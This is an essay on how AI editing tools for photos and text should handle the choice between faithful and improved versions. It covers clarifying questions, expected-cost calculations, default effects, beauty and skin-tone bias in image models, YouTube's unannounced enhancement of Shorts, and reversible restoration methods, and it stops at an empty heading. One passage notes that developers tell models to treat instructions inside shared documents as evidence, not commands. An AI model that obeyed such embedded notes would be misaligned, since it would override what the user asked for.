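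Who made the work matters mainly because an author can approve a change, while an heir can only guess whether the author would have approved it. "My photo" doesn't identify the author, since it can mean a photo the user took, owns or appears in. Metadata can also mislead. When someone photographs a 1930 print with a phone, the new file normally carries the phone's name and the current date, as if the user had just taken the portrait. A file can also contain more than one author's work, as when a family history quotes a grandmother's letter. Even a user who clearly wrote the whole text may want only typos corrected, while a secretary may have full permission to rewrite someone else's text.

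A tool could mistake a note inside the work for part of the user's request. Suppose the aunt who pencilled corrections on the letter had also written "please fix her spelling" at the top. Both companies tell their models not to follow instructions inside a document that the user shares. The note is still evidence of what the aunt wanted, but the user may disagree with her.

A stated purpose is usually the best evidence, and conservators ask for one before they begin. Someone who wants a portrait "for the county archive" probably doesn't want it coloured, while someone who wants it "for a banner at her ninetieth birthday" probably does. But a tool can be told the purpose and still miss what the user wants, as GPT-4o did when it summarised the Reddit request for a more natural birthday photograph. Copies can also outlast their purpose. After the party, the banner portrait may end up in a cousin's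 album as the only clear picture of her as a girl.

Earlier corrections are direct evidence of taste, especially within one conversation. If a model can't tell whether the user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants it to lean towards assuming that the earlier context still applies. An instruction to leave the faces alone should therefore hold when the user later asks for warmer light. Carrying habits from one project to another is riskier, because someone who accepts every rewrite of their work emails may feel differently about the grandmother's letter. Acceptance is also weaker evidence than correction because the user may not have seen the change, so a tool that learns from acceptance alone could learn which changes people fail to notice.

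### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any study. Suppose a tool estimates a 0.6 chance that the user wants fidelity and a 0.4 chance that they want improvement. It counts asking a question as 1 unit of inconvenience to the user and an unwanted improvement as 10. An edit that changes too little counts as 4, because the user has to explain and wait again.

The expected cost of an action is the chance that it is the wrong one multiplied by the cost of being wrong. Improving the work costs 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. A minimal edit costs 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Asking costs 1 whatever the user wants, so the tool should ask. The best choice changes with the costs, even though the user's likely wishes stay the same:

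| Costs | Improve | Minimal edit | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6 | 1.6 | 1 | Ask |
| A timid edit costs 2 | 6 | 0.8 | 1 | Minimal edit |
| A timid edit costs 4 and an unwanted improvement costs 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 | Improve |

In the last row, the tool should improve the work even though the user probably wants fidelity. Many people treat their own drafts this way. If the user can see every change and quickly undo it, a bold attempt does little harm.

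An unwanted improvement does little harm only if the user notices it. Suppose the harm is 1 if the user spots it and 10 if they don't, and they spot it half the time. The average harm is then 5.5, and the expected harm of improving is 0.6 × 5.5 = 3.3, so asking is best again. Improving beats asking only if the user spots the change at least about 93% of the time. A writer might spot changes to their own sentences that often, but a great-grandchild has almost no chance of spotting a change to the face of someone they never met.

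With the original loss values, asking is best when the chance that the user wants fidelity is between 0.1 and 0.75. Above that range the tool should make a minimal edit, and below it the tool should improve the work. Evidence about the user's wishes is valuable when it moves the chance out of this range. Suppose the user wrote "restore", and people who want fidelity are three times as likely to choose that word as people who want improvement. The odds of fidelity rise from 3:2 to 9:2, a chance of about 0.82. A minimal edit now has an expected loss of about 0.73, so the tool can go ahead without asking.

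A tool can easily count the same evidence twice. The grandmother's letter is old, finished and by someone other than the user, but old letters are nearly always finished and by someone else. If the tool treated each feature as a separate sign that tripled the odds, it would go from 60% to about 98% sure that the user wants fidelity. If the three amount to one sign, it should be about 82% sure. With a penalty of 8 for a timid edit, the tool should ask the user at 82%, but at 98% it would go ahead without asking.

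The example also assumes that asking always reveals what the user wants. Suppose the tool still gets this wrong one time in ten, because the question was confusing or the tool misread the reply. The expected loss from asking is then 1 + 0.1 × (6 + 1.6) = 1.76, slightly more than from making the minimal edit without asking. Asking is also worse than the minimal edit if the question itself counts as a loss of 2 instead of 1, as it might for someone with 200 scans to get through.

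Real requests are messier because a user may want both, such as fidelity for the faces and improvement for the stained background. Nobody has measured these harms for real edits, and they don't fall only on the user, since relatives who mistake an invented face for a real one also lose something. The calculation can still show what a developer assumes. A tool that always beautifies makes sense only if people nearly always want that, or if unwanted changes do them very little harm.

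### Ask, offer two versions, or edit lightly and suggest more

A good question names the alternatives, because the user may not know what they are. "Should I keep her spelling or put it into standard English?" takes a few seconds to answer, whereas "How would you like me to improve it?" leaves the user to come up with the options. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to make a program more efficient, and the model asks whether they mean time or space.

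The tear, the blur, the colour and the skin in the portrait all need separate decisions, so one question can't cover everything. OpenAI warns, in a passage about models that carry out long tasks, that asking for confirmation too often could teach users to approve everything automatically. A tool should therefore save its question for the choice where a wrong guess would do the most harm, which in the portrait is probably whether it may invent a face.

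Sometimes the tool should ask for evidence instead of a preference. When glare hides part of a printed page, OpenAI wants the model to ask the user to adjust the page or read it aloud. A photo tool could ask whether the family has another picture of the daughter from about the same time.

Offering two versions suits people who know what they want only when they see it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a tweet about a bakery's Mother's Day sale, and the model writes three in different styles, then asks whether there is anything else to include. This works well for short texts and pictures, because a user can compare two portraits in seconds, but comparing two versions of a twenty-page chapter would take an evening.

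The versions also need to differ in how closely they follow the original. If a tool offers four portraits that are all beautified, the user has no faithful option. When people compare pictures side by side, they tend to favor the more attractive one, whether or not it is faithful. The participants who rated Nano Banana 2's restorations rarely marked a picture down for an altered background. A short note under each version, such as "her face is a guess", would make the comparison fairer.

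Editing minimally and listing further suggestions is closest to what both companies recommend for bugs. For the portrait, the tool would remove the dust, correct the contrast and explain that the missing corner, the blurred face and any colour would need guesswork. For the letter, it would return a transcript with the lost word marked as a gap, and offer a version in standard spelling. The user can accept one suggestion and ignore the rest, which they couldn't do if the tool offered only two complete versions.

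In the worked example, a list of suggestions reduces the loss from a timid edit because the user doesn't have to work out what to ask for next. If the list halves that loss from 4 to 2, the minimal edit has an expected loss of 0.8 and beats asking by only 0.2. A list that takes much effort to read, such as thirty suggestions about a one-page letter, would easily cancel that advantage.

This approach seems the best general default for other people's finished work and for large batches, where the user isn't there to answer. It works poorly when the user has plainly asked for something bold. Someone who wants a poster in the style of a 1950s travel advertisement doesn't need a dust-free scan and a list of possibilities. The approaches can also overlap. OpenAI tells its models to ask and start work at the same time where they can, so the user would get the cautious portrait at once, along with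 one question about the daughter's face.

### Do models ask?

Recent experiments suggest that models often recognise an ambiguous request and answer it anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Most models identified the ambiguous questions fairly well when asked whether a question was ambiguous, often 60–80% of the time, but when asked for an answer, they nearly always gave one. Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, but in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions.

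Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often. The passages didn't help them recognise ambiguous questions, and Su and Cardie think they served mainly as a sign that the question had an answer. An attached photograph or essay might have a similar effect, because it gives the model something to work on immediately, but the experiment didn't cover editing.

Today's tools probably ask questions more often than these results suggest. All ten models are old, with GPT-4.1 among the newest, and the instructions told them to answer, which gave them a good reason not to reply with a question. Someone who types a trivia question also expects an answer, whereas people who hire an editor expect some discussion. Su and Cardie attribute the lack of questions to training that rewards responses people rate as helpful, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

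Getting models to ask whenever they suspected ambiguity wouldn't be enough, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous and would pester people. The models also tended to notice the wrong sort of ambiguity. Human annotators often pointed to scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent or a single battle. The models did so much less often and overused explanations based on shared names. "Enhance this" is also unclear about scope, because it doesn't say how far the tool should go. If the same weakness affects editing, models may miss the ambiguity that matters most there.

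People don't always ask either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared humans with a language model in conversations where a builder follows someone else's instructions. The human builders rarely asked about ambiguous wording. Speakers often seemed to have left things vague to save time, and spelling them out wouldn't have helped. In one exchange, the language model asked which of two things "the previous one" meant. In another, a human builder went ahead without asking what "the same thing" meant, then found that a lot of work had to be mirrored. These are single examples, but they show why acting first is attractive and how it can lead to extra work.

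### How do users respond to being asked?

*Is That Clear?* (2026) compared people who answered a model's clarifying questions with people who received a response straight away. Those who answered questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check the result. They didn't trust the assistant significantly more. Their average rating for the usefulness of its responses was 5.6, compared with 5.4 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

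This is encouraging for developers who worry that questions annoy people, but it is weaker evidence that questions lead to better work. Participants rated faulty responses only 0.35 points less useful than correct ones, so they may have missed some of the faults or not minded them much. Judging a response also took about the same mental effort in both groups, which suggests that the questions didn't make mistakes easier to find.

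The reduced need to double-check is a risk for edited pictures in particular. Image models sometimes change faces even when told to keep them as they were. A user who has just given that instruction will expect the tool to have followed it and, feeling understood, may not look closely enough at the daughter to notice a change.

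## Whose idea of authenticity does a default carry?

A tool that doesn't ask what the user wants usually falls back on a default that its developer chose. Users can often change the outcome afterwards by typing another request or switching off a setting, but research on other kinds of choice suggests that the default still matters a good deal.

### How strong are defaults?

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-in choice, where people had to act to get something, with an opt-out choice, where they got it unless they acted. The opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. If the same increase held for a photo app in which 40% of people would turn on face smoothing themselves, about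 67% would keep it when it was on by default.

The results varied widely. The default clearly worked in 46 of the 58, the effect could have been chance in ten, and the default backfired in two. Defaults had more effect on consumer choices, and when people saw them as a recommendation or as something they already had and would have to give up. A photo app could easily produce both reactions. A user may assume that the software's choice is best, and once the brightened portrait is on the screen, the original looks dull beside it.

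Researchers also disagree about the effect of nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented, such as defaults. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected a large set of nudge studies for the tendency of weak results to go unpublished. The corrected average effect was only 0.04 standard deviations, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), which also describes a separate correction that gave an effect of about zero. Both figures are for nudges in general, so they don't show that defaults fail. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for the same bias and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, though they warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. The 27 points are best read as a rough guide.

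A hidden default may have more effect than the opt-out defaults these researchers studied, which people could decline. Someone who doesn't know that an app smooths faces can't switch the smoothing off.

### How a taste for polish gets into a tool

Developers begin to choose a model's look when they choose its training pictures. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an open image model from 2022, finished its training on pictures that an automatic scorer from the LAION project had rated 5 or more out of 10 for beauty. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) cites research in which LAION's scorer systematically gave higher marks to pictures of women than to pictures of men.

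Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank faces in groups of four and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although two in each group were real photographs. Of the two real photographs, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. They did this when asked about "aesthetic preference" and, less strongly, when asked about "image fidelity/quality". Developers who ask raters about fidelity will therefore also get some judgements of beauty.

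Some public leaderboards rank image models by votes of this kind. When the researchers simulated a leaderboard from their data, attractive AI-generated faces scored 124 points higher than less attractive real ones, which means they would win about two in three comparisons. Attractive real faces scored only 12 points higher than less attractive generated ones, but the attractiveness gap in that comparison was also smaller, at about 10 points out of 100 rather than 34.

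Asking people about every picture would be too slow, so developers train reward models to predict which picture people would prefer, then adjust an image model until its pictures score well. Mannering and colleagues took 100 portraits, altered 40 facial attributes one at a time and scored the results. For four of the five reward models trained on human preferences, the attribute most closely linked to a higher score was "attractive". It came fourth for the fifth model, ImageReward, whose raters had instructions that stressed fidelity and matching the description. CLIP, a general image-and-text model that developers have used to build many reward models, showed no such pattern.

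In a further test, the researchers asked an image model called PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then used a reward model to refine the result. The faces' average attractiveness, which another program rated from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The reward model's score also rose, although the pictures now fitted the request much worse. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found something similar when a request called for an unconventional look. Most of the reward models they tested were worse than the general models they came from at picking the picture that fitted the request, and one sometimes did worse than chance.

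The standard can vary, however. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) trained models to fill missing areas of pictures, which is close to mending a torn print. One reward model gave higher scores to bright, vivid, detailed fills, and another to dim, plain, muted ones. The restored corner of a family portrait could therefore look cheerful or sombre depending on which reward model the developer had used.

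Researchers have documented these steps mostly in open models, which they can retrain and inspect. The beautified portraits from commercial apps may come about in the same way, but this is only an inference. Mannering and colleagues report that most of the open models on one popular leaderboard were trained to some extent on human preferences, but companies with closed models seldom publish what they asked their raters. An app might also smooth skin because its training photographs were already retouched, or because a designer decided it should.

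YouTube's *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens* announced automatic upscaling and reported that the number of channels earning at least $100,000 a year from television viewing had risen by more than 45%. This growth explains why YouTube wants video that looks good on a large screen, but it doesn't show that revenue determined how the upscaler treats faces.

Factory settings can alter an image further after everyone else has finished working on it. Many televisions come with motion smoothing switched on, which inserts estimated frames between the real ones and makes a film look like a live broadcast. In 2018, Tom Cruise made a video asking people to turn it off. The next year, manufacturers and directors announced Filmmaker Mode, a single setting that disables it. In 2020, Google turned face retouching off by default on its new Pixel phones, arguing that filters people hadn't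 chosen could quietly set a standard of beauty.

### Lighter skin and altered faces

In 2017 the selfie app FaceApp offered a filter called "Hot". Users complained that it whitened their skin and made them look more European. The founder, Yaroslav Goncharov, apologised and told The Independent that the cause was "training set bias, not intended behaviour". The company renamed the filter "Spark" to avoid implying that the result was better, but it still lightened skin. Global News reported that the company later removed the filter.

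Newer tools have a less obvious version of the problem, because users haven't asked to look more attractive. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three open image editors 84 portraits and 20 requests, such as showing the person as a doctor, a cleaner or a wheelchair user. None mentioned skin. AI judges found lighter skin in 62–71% of the 5,040 results, depending on the editor. The figure was 72–75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for white people.

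Human raters who checked 500 of the pictures saw the same difference between groups but much less lightening overall, averaging about 0.2 points on a five-point scale compared with nearly 0.6 from the AI judges. Changing the setting can also change the lighting, which might account for some of the lightening. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but there is better evidence for the inequality between groups.

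The researchers reduced unwanted changes in apparent race by adding a description of the person's visible features to the request. With the editor that had made the largest changes, this reduced the change by 1.48 points on a five-point scale for Black people and by 0.06 for white people, whose apparent race had changed little to begin with. Black users therefore had to describe their features in detail to get the fairly faithful portrait that white users could get by default.

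Edits to hair, hats and pose also vary between groups. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six editors, including one of Google's Nano Banana models, and counted about 25 unrequested edits for every 100 instructions. The editors often changed someone's hair colour when asked to change only the style. They made more of these mistakes with men, especially dark-skinned men, and with older people. The result for dark-skinned men is based on photographs of only 16 celebrities, so it needs repeating with more people.

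### Writing suggestions in India and the United States

A writing tool can also start from a standard that the writer never chose. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 60 people in India and 58 in the United States write four short pieces in English: one each on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose who wrote alone and who received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which people could accept by pressing a key.

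Suggestions made the Indian and American pieces more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 on a measure where 1 is the closest possible match in meaning. The Indian writers moved further towards unaided American writing than the Americans did towards unaided Indian writing, though both shifts were small. The researchers also trained a program to tell which country a writer came from. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on unaided writing to 83.5% on writing with suggestions. For the emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60%, compared with 55% for guessing "India" every time.

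Correcting learners' mistakes doesn't seem to explain this, because the Indian writers' grammatical errors fell so little that the change could be due to chance. The content changed as well. People who wrote about Diwali alone mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while those with suggestions wrote more about family gatherings, gifts and happiness.

The study is less conclusive about whether people's choices changed. GPT-4o's first festival suggestion was always Christmas, yet the share of Indian participants who wrote about Christmas rose only from 12.5% to 13.9%. The similarity test treated nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as separate observations, although only 118 people wrote them, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The tool also suggested new text rather than editing a finished draft.

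In a preliminary check, GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions once the text gave an Indian context. So the model could write for Indian users, but it defaulted to Western assumptions unless they supplied that context.

### YouTube alters its creators' videos

In the summer of 2025, several YouTube creators thought their Shorts, the site's brief vertical videos, looked odd. The musician Rick Beato noticed it in a clip of his interview with Pearl Jam's guitarist, according to TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning*. Another musician, Rhett Shull, compared the same video on YouTube and Instagram. YouTube's copy looked smoother, with what he called "an oil painting effect" on his face. PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025) reports that creases in clothing also became sharper and ears sometimes warped,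 but the changes were often hard to spot without a side-by-side comparison.

An edit meant to flatter creators could make them look dishonest. Shull said, "I did not consent to this," and argued that his work depends on viewers trusting that what they see is really him. Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts* reports that he had seen the same effect on the channel of the comedians Rhett & Link and feared that viewers would think the pair were using AI to generate their videos.

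Rene Ritchie, who handles YouTube's relations with creators, replied that the company was running an experiment on selected Shorts, using "traditional machine learning technology" to reduce blur and noise, much as a modern phone does when recording. Samuel Woolley, a disinformation researcher quoted in Ynetnews' *YouTube secretly tests AI video retouching without creators’ consent*, called this description misleading because machine learning is a form of AI. TechRadar pointed out a more important problem, which is that a phone processes the picture before its owner sees it, whereas YouTube changed videos that these creators had already approved.

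On 26 August, Ritchie promised an opt-out. In October, YouTube announced that it would automatically upscale videos uploaded at below 1080p. It said it would keep the original files, let creators opt out, and label the upscaled version so that viewers could choose the original resolution. The feature would cover televisions, phones and web browsers, according to Android Authority (2025).

These terms answer most of the complaints about the summer experiment, but enhancement is still the default. According to YouTube's *Video & audio quality enhancements* help page, YouTube may enhance videos automatically when it expects viewers to benefit. Creators who want their work shown "as close to the original as possible" have to find a box in the advanced settings, on a computer, and their choice applies only to future uploads. This opt-out will mostly reach creators who already know about the enhancements.

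### What do audiences prefer when they know?

Viewers might change their minds about an enhanced picture when they learn how it was made. The obvious test would be to show everyone the same restored photograph and tell only half of them what the software had changed. No one seems to have run that experiment, so the evidence has to come from studies of related questions.

When people don't know that AI has altered a work, they often prefer the altered version. Röttger and colleagues reported that readers who couldn't tell which political paragraphs involved AI found the AI versions clearer. Attractive alterations may also be easier to believe. Mannering and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people saw only real faces but were asked to say which were AI-generated. The more attractive a face was, the more real it seemed to them.

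Believing that AI made a work can make people like it less. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned labels to AI-generated pictures, and people liked the pictures better when the label said a human had made them. But this belief doesn't remove the preference for attractive faces. Participants in the study by Mannering and colleagues believed that every face was artificial and still ranked the attractive ones higher.

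These findings are compatible. Someone could think less of a portrait after learning that software had redrawn it, yet still prefer it to a plainer one that software had also redrawn. A label saying that AI made a whole picture is also much stronger than a note that it corrected the contrast, which viewers might not mind.

### The case for a fidelity default

A user can see that a portrait is still faded and ask for more enhancement, but may never notice that the tool has slightly narrowed a nose. Shull found the changes to his own face by comparing two copies, which most people don't have.

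Defenders of an improvement default can reply that missed improvements are hard to notice too. Someone who doesn't know that software can bring out faint pencil on an old letter won't ask for it, and nobody will read the words. This is a real drawback of caution, but the pencil marks are still in the scan and can be brought out later. By contrast, a photo in which software has narrowed someone's nose may be copied into every album in the family.

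Consent is a second argument for fidelity, because the maker of a work and the people in it have rarely agreed to have it changed. But they didn't agree to the damage either. A woman who sat for a portrait in 1930 might be far more upset by a stain across her face than by a little sharpening, and a descendant who sharpens a private copy hardly wrongs her. The argument is much stronger against a publisher such as YouTube, which showed Shull's audience an altered version of his face under his name when it could have asked him first.

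Small changes also add up. If a tool lightens each portrait by an amount nobody would notice, a single family loses very little. But a historian who later studied a million of those portraits would get a false idea of what people looked like, and no one picture would reveal the mistake. Portrait studios routinely softened wrinkles on the negative in 1930, but many retouchers did that work by hand, each with their own habits. Now a handful of companies supply tools to most of the people who edit pictures. Competition may not help much, since van Nuenen tested models from three companies and all of them moved personal stories in the same stylistic direction.

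### The case for an improvement default

Many people use these tools because something isn't good enough. They can't read a letter, or they have to apply for a job in their second language, and a tool that only corrected a few commas would be of little use to them. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI suggestions cut the average time for a piece of writing from 278 to 180 seconds for Indian participants and from 232 to 161 seconds for Americans.

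Users can ask for a bolder edit only if they know what to ask for. A fluent writer can request "a less stiff opening", while a learner may sense only that something is wrong. The people who most need a bold edit may be the least able to describe it, which is a good reason for a tool to offer one without a precise request.

It is a weaker reason for making the bold edit automatically. Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans 19%, but the Indian participants had to alter suggestions in more of their tasks and gained less speed from each one they accepted. The suggestions helped both groups but suited American writers better. The study also measured speed, not writing quality, so it can't show whether the faster emails were better.

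Supporters of improvement can also object that a fidelity default is condescending. If people like smooth skin and confident paragraphs, a developer who withholds them is replacing the user's taste with a conservator's. Most writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues did choose the AI version when they saw it beside their own paragraph. A company's usage figures are weaker evidence of what people want. If a default alone can raise uptake by about 27 points, the number of people who leave an enhancement on is a poor guide to how many would have turned it on.

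### Is a neutral default possible?

Even leaving a work alone favours some people's values over others'. In Riegl's terms, it suits people who value signs of age and disappoints those who want things to look new. The Nara Document on Authenticity also gives reason to doubt that one standard of authenticity would suit every culture.

An untouched photograph can also carry an older default. For decades, photo laboratories adjusted their colour printing with Kodak's "Shirley cards", reference pictures that normally showed a white woman. Prints made this way often rendered dark skin badly, losing detail that the photographer could see. A tool that faithfully preserves such a print also preserves the laboratory's standard. Correcting the skin tone might bring the picture closer to how the person looked, but the tool would need good evidence of their appearance, not just a general standard of what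 looks nice.

Developers can try to subtract a known bias. Mannering and colleagues adjusted reward scores according to how attractive a face was, so that attractiveness would count only when a request called for it. For one combination of reward model and image generator, this cut the correlation between reward scores and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. But the program that measured attractiveness was trained on labelled photographs of celebrities. The adjustment corrects for those labellers' idea of beauty, so faces that other people find beautiful could still score higher or lower for their looks.

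Making the user choose is closer to neutral than setting a default, and Jachimowicz and colleagues mention it as an alternative. It has the drawbacks of any question, and someone still has to word the options. Calling the edited version "enhanced" makes it sound better than the original, while calling it "altered" makes it sound worse.

A company could also keep its default and be open about it. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* lists disclosure of intent among the features that affect whether a default is legitimate. But disclosure may not weaken a default's influence much. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) told people that a form about end-of-life care had a default that might influence them, and the default still influenced them about as much. A notice that an app "may enhance faces" is more honest than silence,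 but most users will probably still keep the enhanced face.

### One default or several?

No default is neutral, so it makes sense to choose one according to who would be harmed by a mistake. When the tool edits a user's own draft, that is mostly the user, so a bold edit is reasonable. When it alters a stranger's face or a dead relative's letter, a mistake harms people who can't object, so a default of fidelity is easier to defend, even if most users would like the improved version.

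The right default also depends on the product. People expect a new look from a poster maker and a copy from a document scanner. Someone who uploads a video to a hosting site is asking the site to show it, not edit it. The host has to compress and resize the video to show it, but it doesn't have to redraw a face. An opt-in would have suited YouTube's experiment better than an opt-out, though fewer creators would have taken part.

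A default that applies the same rule to everyone can still have unequal results, as Seo and colleagues' tests on portraits show. If a model told to "make only the requested change" lightens dark skin more often than pale skin, it preserves some people's appearance better than others'. Developers can detect this only by measuring the results for each group.

Adapting the default to each user could correct some of these failures, provided the tool relies on what that person has chosen or written. Guessing from nationality would replace one stereotype with another. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, three of the 24 Indian participants who wrote without any suggestions chose Christmas as their favourite festival. A tool that defaulted to Diwali for every Indian user would have been wrong for those three.

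## Can an AI edit be made reversible and visible?

Whatever a tool does by default, a wrong guess does less harm if the user can see what changed and undo it. Conservators have tried to make their changes to damaged paintings both visible and reversible. In two unusual treatments, they changed how a painting looked without repainting it.

### Coloured light on Rothko's murals

Mark Rothko's Harvard Murals (1962) are five large canvases that hung in a university dining room. In *Conservation of a room*, Stenger, Khandekar and colleagues (2016) attribute their colour change to a red pigment that fades in light and to the room's large windows. Conservators changed the light on the murals because the surfaces were too fragile for them to paint in the lost colour, according to Harvard Magazine's *Faded Rothko murals renewed with corrective light* (2014).

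The colour we see depends on the light that reaches a surface and on how much of each colour the surface reflects. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a dark red patch once reflected 30% of red light and 6% of green. The pigment that absorbed green has faded, so the patch now reflects 18% of green and looks washed out. If a projector sends it a third as much green light as before, the viewer's eye again receives the original mixture. The Harvard projector corrected every pixel in this way.

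Nobody had used such a system on paintings before, according to Quartz's *How we restored Harvard's Rothko murals without touching them*. Jens Stenger, one of the scientists, painted a one-third-size copy of a mural with Rothko's pigments for the team to experiment on. The team also fitted shutters to the ceiling lights to keep stray white light from weakening the correction.

The projector also needed target colours, and Harvard Art Museums' *In a New Light* lists three sources for them: slides from 1964, an old colour reference card, and measurements from a sixth panel that Rothko painted for the series but never installed. The slides had faded too, so a laboratory in Basel first had to restore them digitally. The target colours were therefore an estimate, though most families with a faded portrait have far fewer sources to work from.

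The museum could reverse the whole treatment by switching off the projectors. It did so at 4pm each day, according to Harvard Art Museums' *Mark Rothko's Harvard Murals*, and the National Gallery of Art records that the projectors stayed off for an hour. Visitors could then see how much of the colour had come from the light. Visitors who left earlier couldn't have separated paint from projection by looking. A critic in caa.reviews complained that the canvases now "serve primarily as screens" for the correction. That undersells Rothko's brushwork, which the light can't supply, but much of the colour that visitors admired did depend on a computer's estimate.

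### A mask that peels off

Alex Kachkine, an engineering student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who restores paintings as a hobby, published a different method in *Nature* in June 2025. The test piece was a badly damaged fifteenth-century nativity scene on a wooden panel, from Kachkine's own collection. MIT News' *Have a damaged painting?* describes the steps:

1. Clean the painting and remove earlier restorers' paint.
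2. Scan it and make a digital reconstruction of the missing parts.
3. Use software to map the areas that need filling and choose a colour for each spot.
4. Print the fills on thin transparent film, with one layer in colour and a matching layer in white behind it, because coloured ink needs white to show its full range.
5. Align the layers on the painting by hand and fix them with a thin spray of varnish.

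The software found 5,612 damaged areas and filled them with 57,314 colours. The mask covered 66,205 square millimetres, slightly more than a sheet of A4 paper. MIT News reports that the entire process took 3.5 hours, about 66 times faster than Kachkine's estimate for hand restoration. But the press release reproduced by Nature Asia (2025) gives 3.5 hours as the time needed to apply the mask. If that is right, comparing this figure with the time for a complete restoration by hand overstates how much faster the new method is.

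Reports also disagree about which kind of AI Kachkine used. Hatfield (2025), in *Mechanical engineer develops AI-generated digital masks to restore damaged paintings*, describes off-the-shelf generative software. Edwards (2025), in *MIT student prints AI polymer masks to restore paintings in hours*, cites the *Nature* paper and reports that Kachkine avoided image generators such as Stable Diffusion because they distort the picture's geometry, so the printed fills would no longer line up with the holes. Kachkine instead used narrower techniques to colour the cracks and continue simple patterns. Edwards's account is more convincing because it gives the paper's technical reason, which matches Zuo and colleagues' finding that Nano Banana Pro shifted buildings sideways.

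The infant Jesus had lost his face, and Kachkine copied one from another painting attributed to the same artist. This was the largest piece of guesswork in the treatment, and it was Kachkine's decision rather than a model's output. The other painting is good evidence of how the artist painted infants, but it can't show how he painted this one. Brandi would probably have objected to the copied face no matter how easily the film could be removed.

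### What conservators made of the mask

Hartmut Kutzke, a chemist at the University of Oslo's Museum of Cultural History, sees a use for the method but has reservations. Smithsonian magazine's *Graduate Student Develops an A.I.-Based Approach to Restore Time-Damaged Artwork* reports his view that damage is part of a work's history, so a conservator might prefer to reattach loose flakes of paint rather than retouch the work. He also wanted more research into how the varnish affects the painting. In The Guardian's *Researchers create AI-based tool that restores age-damaged artworks in hours* (2025), he suggests that the mask suits paintings of fairly low value that would otherwise stay in storage, but may not suit famous ones.

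The film works only on varnished paintings smooth enough for it to lie flat. Kachkine acknowledges that some people may also reject any film over a painting or find that it spoils the view. In Art-Test's *Will AI take over restoration?* (2025), Anna Pelagotti asks how the method fits older principles such as authenticity and the rule that viewers should be able to recognise a repair. Hatfield reports that viewers can clearly make out the restored areas, which would satisfy that rule, although Kachkine also used research on colour perception to keep misaligned layers from showing.

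Only the mask is reversible. The first step removes earlier restorers' paint, which nobody can put back. If one of those restorers had seen the infant's face before it flaked away, that paint might have been the best evidence of what the face looked like. The method also differs less from ordinary restoration than some reports suggest. Professional codes have long asked for retouching that a later conservator can remove, although Edwards writes that traditional restoration permanently alters a painting.

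The stored file is a more definite advance. Kachkine told MIT News that someone working on the painting in 100 years will know exactly what this treatment added. Conservators already keep written reports and photographs, but a file that records every spot and its colour is much more precise. Euronews (2026) reports that Kutzke values this documentation too. The file will help only if someone keeps it readable for a century. It also needs a note about the infant's face, because a map of colours doesn't record why anyone chose them.

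### Layers and masks on a screen

The simplest way to make an AI edit reversible is to keep an untouched copy of the original file, though the copy alone doesn't show what the tool changed. Reversing the edit afterwards is a poor substitute, because the edit can destroy information. Digital brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so if a tool brightens two pixels of 200 and 230 by 60, both end up at 255. Darkening them by 60 then gives 195 for both, and the original difference between them is lost.

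Layers avoid this by storing the new material separately, as Kachkine's film does. A mask gives each pixel a number, m, between 0 and 1, and the software calculates the visible picture from it:

visible pixel = (1 − m) × original + m × new

Where the mask m is 0, the viewer sees the original exactly. Suppose the user is mending the torn family portrait, and the mask is 1 in the missing corner and 0 everywhere else. The father's new hand then can't affect anyone's face, and the user can hide the hand with one click. If the hand, the colour and the sharpened face are on separate layers, the user can keep the hand and reject the sharpened face.

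Many AI image tools redraw the whole picture, so m is 1 everywhere. The original is just as safe, and the user can still remove that single layer, but they can't accept the repaired corner without also accepting any changes to the faces. Layers also disappear when someone exports the picture as an ordinary JPEG to send to relatives, because that format stores only the combined image.

Side-by-side comparison needs no special file and works well for a change of overall colour or a new backdrop. It works badly for small changes, because the viewer has to remember one version while looking at the other. Subtracting one picture from the other can highlight differences automatically, but if a tool has redrawn everything slightly, the whole picture is highlighted and a changed nose looks no more important than slight changes to the wallpaper.

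### Tracked changes in text

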